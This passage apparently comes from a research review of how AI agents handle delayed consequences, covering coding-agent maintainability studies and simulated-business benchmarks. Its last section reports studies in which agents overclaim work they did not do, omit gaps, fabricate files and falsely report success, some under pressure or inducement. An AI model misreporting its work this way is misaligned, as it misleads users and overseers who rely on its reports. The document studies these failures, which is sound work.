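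Three or four weeks may be too short for the slowest harms, such as fading skills or shifting beliefs. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also points out that trial participants talk to the chatbot on a schedule and know that researchers are recording them, so they may not behave like ordinary users.

### Building on an agent's own code

Software allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can have an agent work on two versions of the same project. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, did this with 100 sequences of three tasks, drawn from real changes to 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third tasks in each sequence twice, once from the code human developers had left after the earlier tasks and once from the code the agent itself had left. Both attempts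 used the same instructions, model and hidden tests.

The comparison covered 1,996 matched pairs across five coding systems and two models. Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they built on their own work. Chance is an unlikely explanation for this gap, because on the first task of each sequence, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

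The gap grew to 14.0 points under a stricter standard, which required the agent to solve the new task and leave all the tests from earlier tasks passing. The reason might be that the agent's code was badly organised and hard to extend, or that it contained earlier failures nobody had fixed. Pan and colleagues separated these explanations by checking whether the agent's code passed the earlier tests before the new task began.

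| State of the agent's code at the start | Pairs | Full success from developers' code | Full success from agent's code | Difference in new tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 points |
| Already failing earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passing all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Most of the loss occurred where the agent's own earlier code had failed tests. When that code had passed every test, the agent did about as well as it did on the developers' code, and the small differences in the last row could easily be due to chance.

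The 14.0-point figure, however, counts some failures twice. An agent that fails the first task begins the second with failing tests, and since nobody tells it about them, it will usually fail the stricter standard again. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. Much of this "debt" is unfinished work that the right test would have revealed at once. The 7.6-point loss on the new tasks is better evidence of a knock-on effect because it doesn't count the old failures again.

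In one project, a fault spread from one task to the next. An agent had to write a function that reads a code change from a piece of text. It split the text into lines in a way that dropped the line endings, and failed the hidden tests. Its next task was to make a related part of the program accept text too. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it copied the faulty method and failed again.

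In another project, a fault did surface late. The agent's task was to make a scheduling program work with Python 3, which had dropped a command called `xrange`. The human developer defined the old name once for the whole file, while the agent replaced it only in the places the task involved. Both solutions passed the tests for that task and the next. Developers later added code that used the old name. When the agent attempted its third task on top of its own earlier solution, 8 of the 10 tests failed because the name was undefined. Running the first task's tests more often would not have caught this, because the code that broke did not exist yet.

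In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) took tasks from four collections of software problems, deleted the bodies of the relevant functions, and had an agent rewrite them. To control for early failures, they kept only rewrites that passed all the existing tests. They also excluded rewrites that already solved the next problem. The same agent then attempted that next problem twice, once starting from the human code and once from its own rewrite.

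Even so, agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task collection. The largest drop was 13.1 points, when GLM 4.7's success rate fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. The clearest gain was 6.2 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but that comparison had 16 tasks, so the gain is one extra success.

Changes in how the code checked its inputs or handled errors were a better clue to the losses than standard measures of code complexity, which did not explain them. For example, an agent's version might quietly return an empty value where the human version would stop with an error. Among tasks that succeeded on only one of the two versions, such a change nearly doubled the odds that it was the human version. A language model that examined the failures on agent-written code traced about a fifth of them to these differences. Most of the others remain unexplained.

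The two studies therefore disagree about whether agent-written code causes trouble after it has passed its tests, but by less than it first appears. For code that passed all earlier tests, Pan and colleagues' estimate for new tasks has a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 1.1. Patel and colleagues found an average loss of about 4 points on bug fixes, just outside that range, and larger losses on other kinds of work. Patel and colleagues also used older models. Developers wrote the later tests with their own code in mind, so an agent's code may sometimes have failed them because it handled errors in a different but reasonable way.

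Passing the earlier tests clearly removes a large part of the problem, but perhaps not all of it. Neither study had people build on the agents' code, so the burden on human maintainers could be higher or lower than these results suggest.

Developers could bring some of this late evidence into training. After an agent finishes a repair, they could give it a second task on the resulting code and count the outcome towards the score for the first. Each attempt would require at least one more rollout, and a fault like the missing `xrange` would appear only if the second task involved the affected code. But when a test failed, the developers could restore the saved project, replace the earlier change with a different one and find out whether the original change was responsible.

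Researchers can't observe how the same person would have fared with a different chatbot, so trials can only compare groups and measure an average difference. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the difference of 0.19 points in social satisfaction followed 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. A developer who wanted to train on that result would have to work out how much each of 84 or more replies contributed to it, without knowing which participants would have been happier with the neutral version.

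## How well do agents act on consequences that arrive weeks later?

In a simulated business, researchers can run the same customers through the same three months twice, change one decision and measure the difference, which is impossible in a trial with real people. They can also observe how an agent responds when the results of its own mistakes appear weeks later.

Suppose an agent buys stock for a food wholesaler and delivers too little to a restaurant, which then orders less over the following weeks. To limit the damage, the agent must notice that orders are falling, attribute the fall to its own short deliveries, and make later deliveries complete. A failure at any of these steps lowers profit, so profit alone can't show which step failed. *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates a vending-machine business, likewise argues that the final results of long tests reveal little about why agents succeed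 or fail.

Besides running for a long time, a good test should include pairs of simulated worlds that look identical on the first day but differ in a hidden way, such as whether customers react to short deliveries. If an agent becomes equally careful in both worlds, lost customers can't be the reason, because in one of them it hasn't lost any. The hidden effect should also be slow. The instructions should not reveal it, or the agent could avoid the harm without learning from experience. If researchers can restart the simulation from any saved state, they can change one decision and see how much difference it made. Simple rule-based players show what the business can earn without learning. Without that comparison, researchers couldn't tell whether an agent lost money because it made poor decisions or because the business could not make a profit.

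### A wholesaler with slow-acting mistakes

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, which has all these features. A model spends 90 simulated days buying fresh produce for a wholesaler. The business sells 18 to 20 products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers, its "accounts". Each morning starts a new conversation, so the model has only the information it finds in the company's records and its own notebook.

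Sales records understate demand when a product runs out, because they include only what shoppers managed to buy. If a product sells 9 kilograms on a day when it was out of stock for 8 of the 16 opening hours, demand was probably about 18 kilograms. A buyer who orders 9 kilograms for the next day will run out again, and the new sales figures will make 9 look like the right amount.

Short deliveries can also drive accounts away. In some versions of each business, three weeks of deliveries that fall 10% short reduce an account's volume by two thirds. The model can switch on protection, which automatically buys any missing produce at a local market for about 2.5 times the wholesale price. These purchases often lose money on the order, so leaving protection off saves money immediately, while the lost orders come weeks later. But the purchases also use up cash the business needs for its next wholesale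 orders.

Each of six businesses runs under three conditions, which makes 18 tasks. Accounts react to shortfalls in customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters, but not in normal quarters. In supplier-shock quarters, the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. All three conditions look the same to the model on the first day.

The score is the change in the value of the business after the last day. A model could raise a simpler measure of profit by neglecting customers near the end, so the score also subtracts an estimate of the sales the business will lose over the next 28 days because accounts have shrunk. This resembles the correction for truncated episodes, and the researchers can make it here because they wrote the rules for how customers leave.

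Bansal and colleagues tried four other hidden changes, including a fall in the quality of suppliers' produce, but dropped them because ignoring them cost too little in most of the businesses. They kept only changes that did enough harm to matter, so the results can't show how common such harms would be in a real company.

The simplest rule-based player adjusts past sales figures to account for empty shelves, then orders enough to cover booked orders and demand over the delivery time plus another day and a half. It never changes this approach, and it earned an average of $6,412 per quarter. A scripted expert that also used wholesalers' practical knowledge earned $10,795, and a solver with advance knowledge of the future earned $16,923.

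Only 3 of the 16 models beat the fixed rule on average over 859 runs. The table shows some of their results. "Changed" quarters are the customer-loss and supplier-shock quarters combined.

| Buyer | Average profit | Normal quarters | Changed quarters | Drop from normal to changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 | $3,594 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 | $2,465 |
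| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 | $7,905 |
| Fixed rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 | $5,459 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $1,501 | $4,597 | −$46 | $4,643 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 | $12,741 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 | $16,171 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 | $12,825 |

Several models were competent buyers until their mistakes had delayed effects. Claude Opus 5.5 earned nearly as much as the fixed rule in normal quarters but lost money in the changed ones. Claude Fable 5.2 earned more than any other model in normal quarters but only matched the fixed rule in the changed ones.

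The three models with the smallest drops were the two Gemini models and GPT-6 Astra. By day 14 of customer-loss quarters, the Gemini models had protected all of their account products, and GPT-6 Astra had protected 93.5%. The Gemini models also had full protection by day 14 in normal quarters, so they were probably following a standing precaution. GPT-6 Astra had protected 77.5% in normal quarters, so some early learning is possible. A precaution is a good way to avoid harm, but it doesn't require the agent to trace the harm to its cause.

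### From diagnosis to action

Bansal and colleagues examined 485 runs from nine of the models in more detail. In 136 cases, a model wrote a numerical forecast of demand. In 107 of them (78.7%), it then stocked less than 60% of the amount it had forecast.

In one run, GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven days in a row and planned to raise its forecast modestly. But it kept ordering far less than suppliers were offering, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

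The researchers also looked at 50 cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written, after a week of empty shelves, that it should order more. The models raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed the episodes with the orders the notes called for, the value of the business rose by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, so the plans were sound and the models lost money by not following them.

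In most quarters with customer loss, models did not link falling orders to their own short deliveries. They made the link in 69 of the 323 quarters in which accounts reacted to shortfalls (21.4%). Models both wrote down the link and extended protection to all six accounts within three mornings in only 12 of those 69 quarters, or 3.7% of all 323.

Grok 4.7 recorded the link in 26 runs but did not act within three mornings in any of them, while orders from unprotected accounts fell by more than 80%. On day 33 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 blamed the fall on outside demand, and it did not switch on protection until day 71.

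The two percentages probably underestimate how much the models understood. Some of the 323 quarters come from models that protected their accounts early and had little loss to explain. Notes are also an incomplete record of a model's reasoning, and the reasoning summaries that most companies release are even less complete. In 91 cases where GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had explained in its notebook why it was holding back an order, the company's summary never included the explanation. DeepSeek releases its model's reasoning unsummarised, and the explanation appeared in that reasoning in 43 of 45 cases.

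The paired worlds provide a check that doesn't depend on what models write. For each model, Bansal and colleagues measured how much protection it added between day 14 and day 88 of the customer-loss quarters, then subtracted what it added over the same days of normal quarters. Claude Fable 5.1 added 13 percentage points in customer-loss quarters but 26 in normal quarters, so the 13-point increase isn't evidence of learning. Claude Fable 5.2 had the largest difference in the expected direction, 20 points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −4 to +44. None of the 15 models in this comparison had an interval entirely above zero.

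Grok 4.7 illustrates why the pairs are useful. In both versions of one business, it concluded that shortfalls did not reduce future orders, and it left protection off. This conclusion was correct in the normal version, but in the other version its unprotected accounts shrank to 11% to 20% of their usual volume. On the last day, its notes still listed the question of whether shortfalls reduced future orders as unverified.

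In a few runs, agents did act on the evidence. In one, Gemini 4 Argon had protected only two of six accounts by day 2. On day 10 it compared the two groups and found that the protected accounts were ordering as much as ever, while orders from the other four had fallen by 40% to 50%. It protected those four that morning. Because the model had happened to leave some accounts unprotected, the comparison worked as a controlled experiment and ruled out a general fall in demand.

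Agents can also lose track of what caused a result when they fail to save notes. The simulator rejects notes above a certain length and returns an instruction to save them in parts. Gemini 4 Argon often tried to rewrite its whole notebook at once, and it recovered from only 44% of these rejections on the same day. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went at least 40 days in a row without saving a note. Since each morning starts a new conversation, it lost anything it had worked out on those days.

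### Training on saved mornings

Bansal and colleagues also used the simulator to train open-weight models. They first rewarded one skill, restocking onions after a shortage, by scoring each morning's decision separately against the fixed rule. Training raised this daily score but lowered profit over 90 days, and the improvement did not carry over to other businesses.

The onion score was a proxy reward that left out many of an order's effects on the rest of the business. Products share storage space, cash, and delivery trucks that have minimum loads. Some early trained models ordered so much that the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in a quarter. A score for the whole quarter includes refusal fees and spoilage.

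Next, the researchers trained a model to imitate 44 of the most profitable runs by stronger models. It became much better at predicting their next commands. But when it took over a business on day 60, it failed before the end of the quarter in 17 of 24 attempts, mostly because of malformed commands, and it never beat the run it had taken over from. This is probably because the records contained the stronger models' actions without their private reasoning, so the imitator learned to issue long series of commands without the reasoning the stronger models had used to keep track of them.

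The main experiment used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and started each attempt partway through an archived run. The trainer picked a morning between day 60 and day 85 and replayed the run to that point to restore the business exactly as it was. Four copies of the model each continued from there to the end of the quarter, facing the same future demand and supplier problems. Each copy got a reward of 1 if it finished properly with more profit than the archived run, and 0 otherwise.

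The advantage is (reward − average reward)/average reward. If one of the four succeeds, it gets +3 and the others get −1 each. If two succeed, they get +1 each and the other two get −1 each. The table shows one group, which started on day 60 of a quarter in which the archived run had lost $3,632.

| Continuation | Profit for the quarter | Compared with the archived run | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
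| First success | −$2,725 | +$907 | +1 |
| Second success | −$2,883 | +$748 | +1 |
| Switched protection off | −$3,725 | −$94 | −1 |
| Ran out of cash | −$3,737 | −$105 | −1 |

A yes-or-no reward discards a lot of information. The last two attempts missed the target by only about $100 but got the same reward as a complete breakdown. However, a rival method that based its reward on dollars failed in a more damaging way.

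With dollar rewards, the trainer compared each attempt's profit with the average of the other three. An attempt that broke down scored −$65,000. If one attempt broke down and the other three each finished at −$20,000, each of those three would be $15,000 above the average it was compared with, so training would strongly reinforce it even if it had bought badly. In groups with completed attempts both above and below the archived profit, the better ones earned on average only $721 more than the worse ones. Breakdowns therefore influenced training far more than the differences the researchers wanted the model to learn from.

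Over four updates from identical starting points, the share of attempts that finished fell from 100% to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% for the yes-or-no method. After two more updates, the dollar-trained model wrote about 2.5 times as much per call and finished only half its attempts, although these updates also started from earlier mornings. The two methods also calculated advantages differently, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the yes-or-no reward. A smaller penalty for breakdowns might have helped the dollar method too.

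The yes-or-no training used only 64 continuations, and half of the 16 groups gave no signal because every attempt within the group had the same result. Bansal and colleagues then tested the trained and untrained versions of the model on a business they had kept out of training and development. Each version ran for 12 quarters with the same instructions.

| Result on the test business | Untrained | Trained |
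|---|---|---|
| Recognised that empty shelves hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Protected every account from the first day | 10 of 12 quarters | 12 of 12 quarters |
| Reversals of protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters losing more than $10,000 | 3 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Average profit | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training barely changed what the model recognised but made its actions much more consistent. In its worst quarter, the untrained model drew the wrong conclusion from one customer's normal order after a shortfall. It issued 31 commands over two days to switch protection off, shorted customers by 441 kilograms and lost $13,913.

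The effect on profit is uncertain. The gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% interval runs from a loss of about $700 to a gain of about $3,700. The fall in severe-loss quarters from 25% to 8% is a difference of two quarters and could easily be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues' declared selection rule favored the untrained version on the business used for development, but they went on to test both versions.

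The model also probably did not learn much about delayed harm in particular. In the individual results, the average gain was $1,191 in normal quarters, where shortfalls drive no customers away, and $1,063 in customer-loss quarters. The gain was larger in supplier-shock quarters, at $2,212, but with four quarters per condition these differences are very noisy. These results fit a general improvement in buying at least as well as they fit better handling of lost customers.

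Both versions already had instructions to protect every account from the first morning and seldom switch protection off. The researchers had worked out this rule from the records of the businesses used in training. Because the model did not have to work out why customers leave, the test shows only whether training helps it follow a rule it was given. Training also covered only the last 5 to 30 days of a quarter, so a decision made on day 10 could never receive a reward. Bansal and colleagues suggest starting training earlier in the quarter as a next step.

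Acting consistently also cost the trained model money. It spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency produce, while GPT-6 Astra, running the same business, spent $4,190 and made a profit of $1,969. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending was on produce it could have bought from a wholesaler on credit. The researchers suspect this happened because another of their instructions told the model to keep stock low enough to sell before its price dropped. The model held less than a day's stock on average, while its suppliers took about 1.3 days to deliver.

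An earlier comparison on the development business shows how an agent would benefit from working out which kind of world it is in. When Bansal and colleagues added the protection rule and the limit on stock to the untrained model's instructions, profit rose by $10,616 in customer-loss quarters and fell by $9,346 in normal ones. These averages come from few runs, and the comparison changed two rules at once. Still, a fixed precaution lowers profit when the danger is absent, and an agent can avoid that loss only if it can tell from the evidence whether the danger is present.

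### Other simulated businesses

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had models manage stock for an electronics importer, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had them run a software start-up, and *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had them operate a vending machine. The AI-testing company Andon Labs has since made a harder version of *Vending-Bench*. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes that version's scoring and gives a rough human benchmark, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a more recent result.

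| Test | Simulated time | Yardstick | Leading result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMB Bench | 90 days | Fixed rule: $6,412 | GPT-6 Astra: $7,749 |
| STOCKTAKE | 26 weeks | Simple rule: 0; expert reference: 1 | GPT-5.4: 0.62 |
| CEO-Bench | 500 days | Fixed rule: $15.8 million | Claude Fable 5: $12.6 million (best of three runs) |
| Vending-Bench 2 | 1 year | Strong human: about $63,000 (estimate) | Claude Opus 5: $11,182 (competing with two other models) |

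The last three results are from the summer of 2026 and do not include the models that led SMB Bench. The human estimate for Vending-Bench 2 assumes no competition, so the two figures in its row are not directly comparable.

STOCKTAKE separates noticing from acting especially well. Each week the model reads noisy signs of six hidden conditions, such as congestion at the port or a failing supplier, then places an order and explains it in writing. Deb and Krishnan compare its costs with those of a simple rule that ignores all the signs, and with those of a reference program that reads the same signs and calculates the probability of each condition. The score is

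skill = (simple rule's cost − model's cost)/(simple rule's cost − reference's cost)

In one run the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. The model saved $562 compared with the simple rule and the reference saved $2,169, so the model's skill was 562/2,169, or 0.26. The reference uses the true probabilities behind the simulation, which the models get only as a description in words. But it has no access to the hidden conditions either, so a low score is harder to blame on missing information.

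The four models identified between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually in the week the problems began. But their average skill scores ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 to −0.23 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which did worse than a rule that detected no problems. The two models with negative scores spotted problems slightly faster than the two with positive scores.

Some models reacted too little to disruptions and others too much. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a blocked port but stopped ordering because it was counting on 104 units stuck behind the blockage, and its shelves were empty for four weeks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly identified a two-week canal closure but responded with so many orders and fees that the response cost more than the closure.

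In STOCKTAKE, every shock is scripted and the model's actions cannot change it, so models never have to trace a problem to their own conduct. Models noticed these shocks at a high rate, while the attribution rate in SMB Bench was 21.4%, which suggests that agents identify outside problems more easily than problems they have caused. The comparison is loose, however, because the tests used different models and STOCKTAKE's instructions describe the kinds of problem that can occur.

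CEO-Bench includes self-inflicted harm. Spending on a product reduces cash immediately, but affects sales and reputation only weeks later. The agent also can't see how satisfied customers are. Every week, Chen and colleagues asked models to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller forecasting errors than three models that went bankrupt in every run. This fits the idea that success requires anticipating delayed effects, but the better models could simply be better at everything.

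Results varied widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol finished one run with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. No model beat the fixed rule, but Chen and colleagues had chosen the rule's best settings by testing a range of them in the simulator, and the models had no such practice. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, no model they tested finished with more money than it started with. Long delays are therefore only part of the difficulty, though a shorter simulation also gives the company less time to earn back what it spends on growth.

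*Vending-Bench* tests whether a model stays coherent over a long run of simple tasks, and finds that performance often deteriorates. Version 2 adds unreliable deliveries, hostile suppliers and refund demands, and its only headline score is the money left at the end of the year. That balance alone doesn't show whether a model failed to link late results to earlier decisions, bargained badly, or dealt dishonestly with rivals and suppliers. Chen and colleagues also criticise the use of a language model to play the suppliers, because that model may reward promises no real supplier would believe.

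Much simpler tests measure only whether an agent will wait. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) adapted the Stanford marshmallow experiment, offering a small model 1 point immediately or 2 points if it waited about 20 simulated minutes. The model waited to the end in 76% of 19,200 attempts. Many of the failures occurred when it was told to play a child or someone who craved sweets. Without such roles, nearly every attempt succeeded. But the model was told at the start that waiting would earn more points, so it had no hidden consequence to discover.

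Older reinforcement-learning tests often hide the connection between an action and its later consequence. In a typical design, an agent can pick up a key early and learn only much later that it opens the door to a reward. The agent plays the same small world thousands of times, so it can learn the connection through repetition. A model in SMB Bench gets one quarter and has to work out why a customer is leaving before that customer has gone.

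## How often do agents report work they did not do?

Evidence that an agent lost a customer through short deliveries takes weeks to arrive, but evidence that it skipped a file the user asked it to read exists before it writes its final report, because the file's contents are missing from its record. Most users read only the report, though, so a false one can go unnoticed.

### Overclaims, omissions and deception

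Suppose a user asks an agent to review 40 files and it opens only 25. If it reports that it reviewed all 40, that is an overclaim, because its record contradicts the report. If it lists the problems it found but doesn't mention the other 15 files, that is an omission. If it tells the user that it read only 25, the report is honest, though the work is incomplete.

Anyone can apply these labels by comparing the report with the record, without knowing what the agent was trying to do. An agent might overclaim because it lost track of a long task, left an important detail out of its summary, or was trying to look successful.

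Deception ordinarily requires an intention to create a false belief, but researchers use the word in different ways. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines it in terms of intent, as goal-directed behaviour that misrepresents the situation in pursuit of the agent's objectives. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any report that materially misleads the user, whatever the agent intended, but counts a report as concealing or playing down a problem only if the agent had already observed the problem.

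*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "upward deception" to mean a report that looks like success when the record shows failure. In all three papers, a language model judges the agent's behaviour against known facts. Even the DecepEval figures therefore count misleading behaviour, from which intent can only be inferred.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

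Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents on work they could finish. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: planning a software team's next few weeks from its backlog, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing a cloud configuration, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The files for each task fit within every model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. The researchers gave the agents working tools, put no pressure on them in the instructions, and asked them to explain how they had scoped their reviews.

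Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, which left 1,140 runs. To check what an agent had read, the researchers found lines that appear in only one file and looked for them in the output of the agent's tools. A file counted as "touched" if one such line appeared, even if a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts) had read it. A language model then compared each final report with the list of untouched files.

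| Result | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.1% | – |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, or 54.6% of all runs, they misled the reader by omission or overclaim. The standard was lenient. In 17.8% of the runs where agents touched every file, they read less than half of the lines, and the test would not have counted a claim to have read those files in full as an overclaim.

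The models misled readers in different ways. Each model in the next table completed 100 runs.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Omission | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |

Grok-4.6 misled the reader in 62 of its 100 reports, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 5. All of Claude Opus 5's misleading reports contained explicit false claims. Grok-4.6 made the fewest explicit false claims, so a test that counted only those would rank it as the most truthful.

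In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring subagents produced more complete reviews. Of the reviews that were still incomplete, between 83% and 100% misled the reader, depending on the model, and for the Claude models this share was higher than when subagents were prohibited. Delegation also changes which reviews remain incomplete, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that delegation makes agents less honest. The main agent may simply be passing on its subagents' claims without verifying them. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can do this.

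The researchers had also planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of them, while agents that touched every file missed 32.4%. The misses came mainly from unread text, not from the false claim. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and fewer than 2% when they hadn't.

Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of these runs were proof reviews, where defects were hard to find. But their readers at least knew that part of the work remained, while a reader who believes an overclaim has no reason to check the files where the agent most likely missed something.

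These rates come from long, tedious review tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to require thorough reading because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they mostly used Claude Opus while designing them. Five tasks also can't represent everything agents do.

### Adding obstacles and pressure

Guo and colleagues tested 11 models, most of them released in 2025, on 200 tasks that the models could not complete as instructed. The table shows how often the models failed to report the problem. For the unreadable file, it shows how often they answered from a similar file without saying so.

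| Obstacle | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | 53.6% | 2.5–90.0% |
| The agent has no download tool | 72.0% | 30.0–97.5% |
| The file to download does not exist | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

On average, in 45% of cases where the file did not exist, agents made one up and saved it without any hint that it was synthetic. Some of these made-up files were medical records.

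Many tasks required an answer in a strict format, such as one choice from a list, which left little room to report a failure. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three models, the rate of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Instructions not to guess and to report problems also helped, but the same three models still left 25% to 50% of failures unreported.

DecepEval has 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, but one is neutral and the other adds pressure in the form of a threat, a reward, weak checking or a conflicting demand. The rates of behaviour judged deceptive, averaged over nine models, were as follows.

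| Kind of task | Neutral | With an inducement |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 31.3% | 87.0% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that coding had the lowest rate under inducement because programs come with tests that expose false claims. On the long tasks, Grok 4.5's rate rose from 3.1% under neutral conditions to 99.6% under inducement, so a model's behaviour without inducement can be a poor guide to its behaviour with it.

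Some inducements come close to asking for a misleading report. In one, a department requires the agent to keep its original conclusion without reopening the review, even though new evidence contradicts that conclusion. An agent that complies may be following instructions too readily. More pressure didn't always produce more deception. When Xu and colleagues combined inducements for Claude Opus 5, deception fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with four, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. The combined pressure may have been easier to recognise as manipulation.

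AgentDecept tests agents in simulated versions of services such as Gmail, Amazon and Spotify. Its 477 tasks include pressures such as a notice that threatens the agent's future use, an order from someone in authority, or a corrupted file, but they always allow an honest response. Across nine models, the share of runs judged deceptive ranged from zero for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with GPT-6 Astra at 1.7%. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email searches and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible thread.

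Pressure doesn't explain every case. Zhang and colleagues reran 24 tasks on which Gemini 3.8 Flash had misled the user after an early notice, this time delaying the notice until turn 15. Six runs were still deceptive, and four of those showed no sign that the notice had reached the agent.

### Scores that ignore the report

In one AgentDecept task, agents had to forward the user's friend an email with a return label attached, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user about the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

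More often, an honest report and a false one would earn the same score. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, point out that a benchmark that scores only the result gives a failed run the same mark whether the agent admits the failure or claims success. If a trainer used that score as the reward, both runs would have the same advantage, so the update would not favour the honest report.

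Sediqin and colleagues checked agents' reports as well as their scores. They looked at five models' attempts at professional tasks and reran the graders on the saved work for the 97 tasks where this was possible. They counted a claim of success as false only if the new grading confirmed the failure or the saved output contradicted a specific statement. The number of tasks with confirmed false claims ranged from 17 for Claude Opus 5 to 55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In about half of Sonnet's cases, the false claim had no concrete defect behind it. Typically the agent had overclaimed by saying that all checks passed when its own numbers already fell short.

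Other false claims may have been sincere mistakes, like the report in the empty-list example. Sediqin and colleagues call a confirmed false claim a "lie" but say the label does not show that the agent knew the claim was false.

A language model that reads the report may not be able to tell whether the agent did the work. Sediqin and colleagues cite work by Advani and colleagues in which confident wording swayed the models judging claims of success. No version of the judge scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

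### The same models in different tests

Two models appear in all four of the 2026 tests, and the results show how little a single rate reveals about a model.

| Test | What the rate counts | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports, all reviews | 36.0% | 56.0% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Misleading reports, incomplete reviews only | 59.0% | 94.9% |
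| Xu and colleagues, long tasks, neutral | Runs judged deceptive | 58.3% | 1.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, long tasks, induced | Runs judged deceptive | 83.3% | 47.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Runs judged deceptive, unclear cases excluded | 0% | 15.0% |
| Sediqin and colleagues | Tasks with a confirmed false claim of success | 17.5% | 41.2% |

Opus 5 looks more truthful in three of the tests and much less truthful in DecepEval. Part of the difference comes from the denominator, since leaving out the complete reviews raises both models' rates in OverclaimBench without any change in behaviour. The tests also used different agent software and different judges, and they count different failings, such as ignoring new evidence in a long case file or claiming to have read a file that the agent skipped.

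### Reports from real use

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions from September 2024 to April 2026. They found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its work in 22.58% of these episodes, for example by claiming that a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed otherwise.

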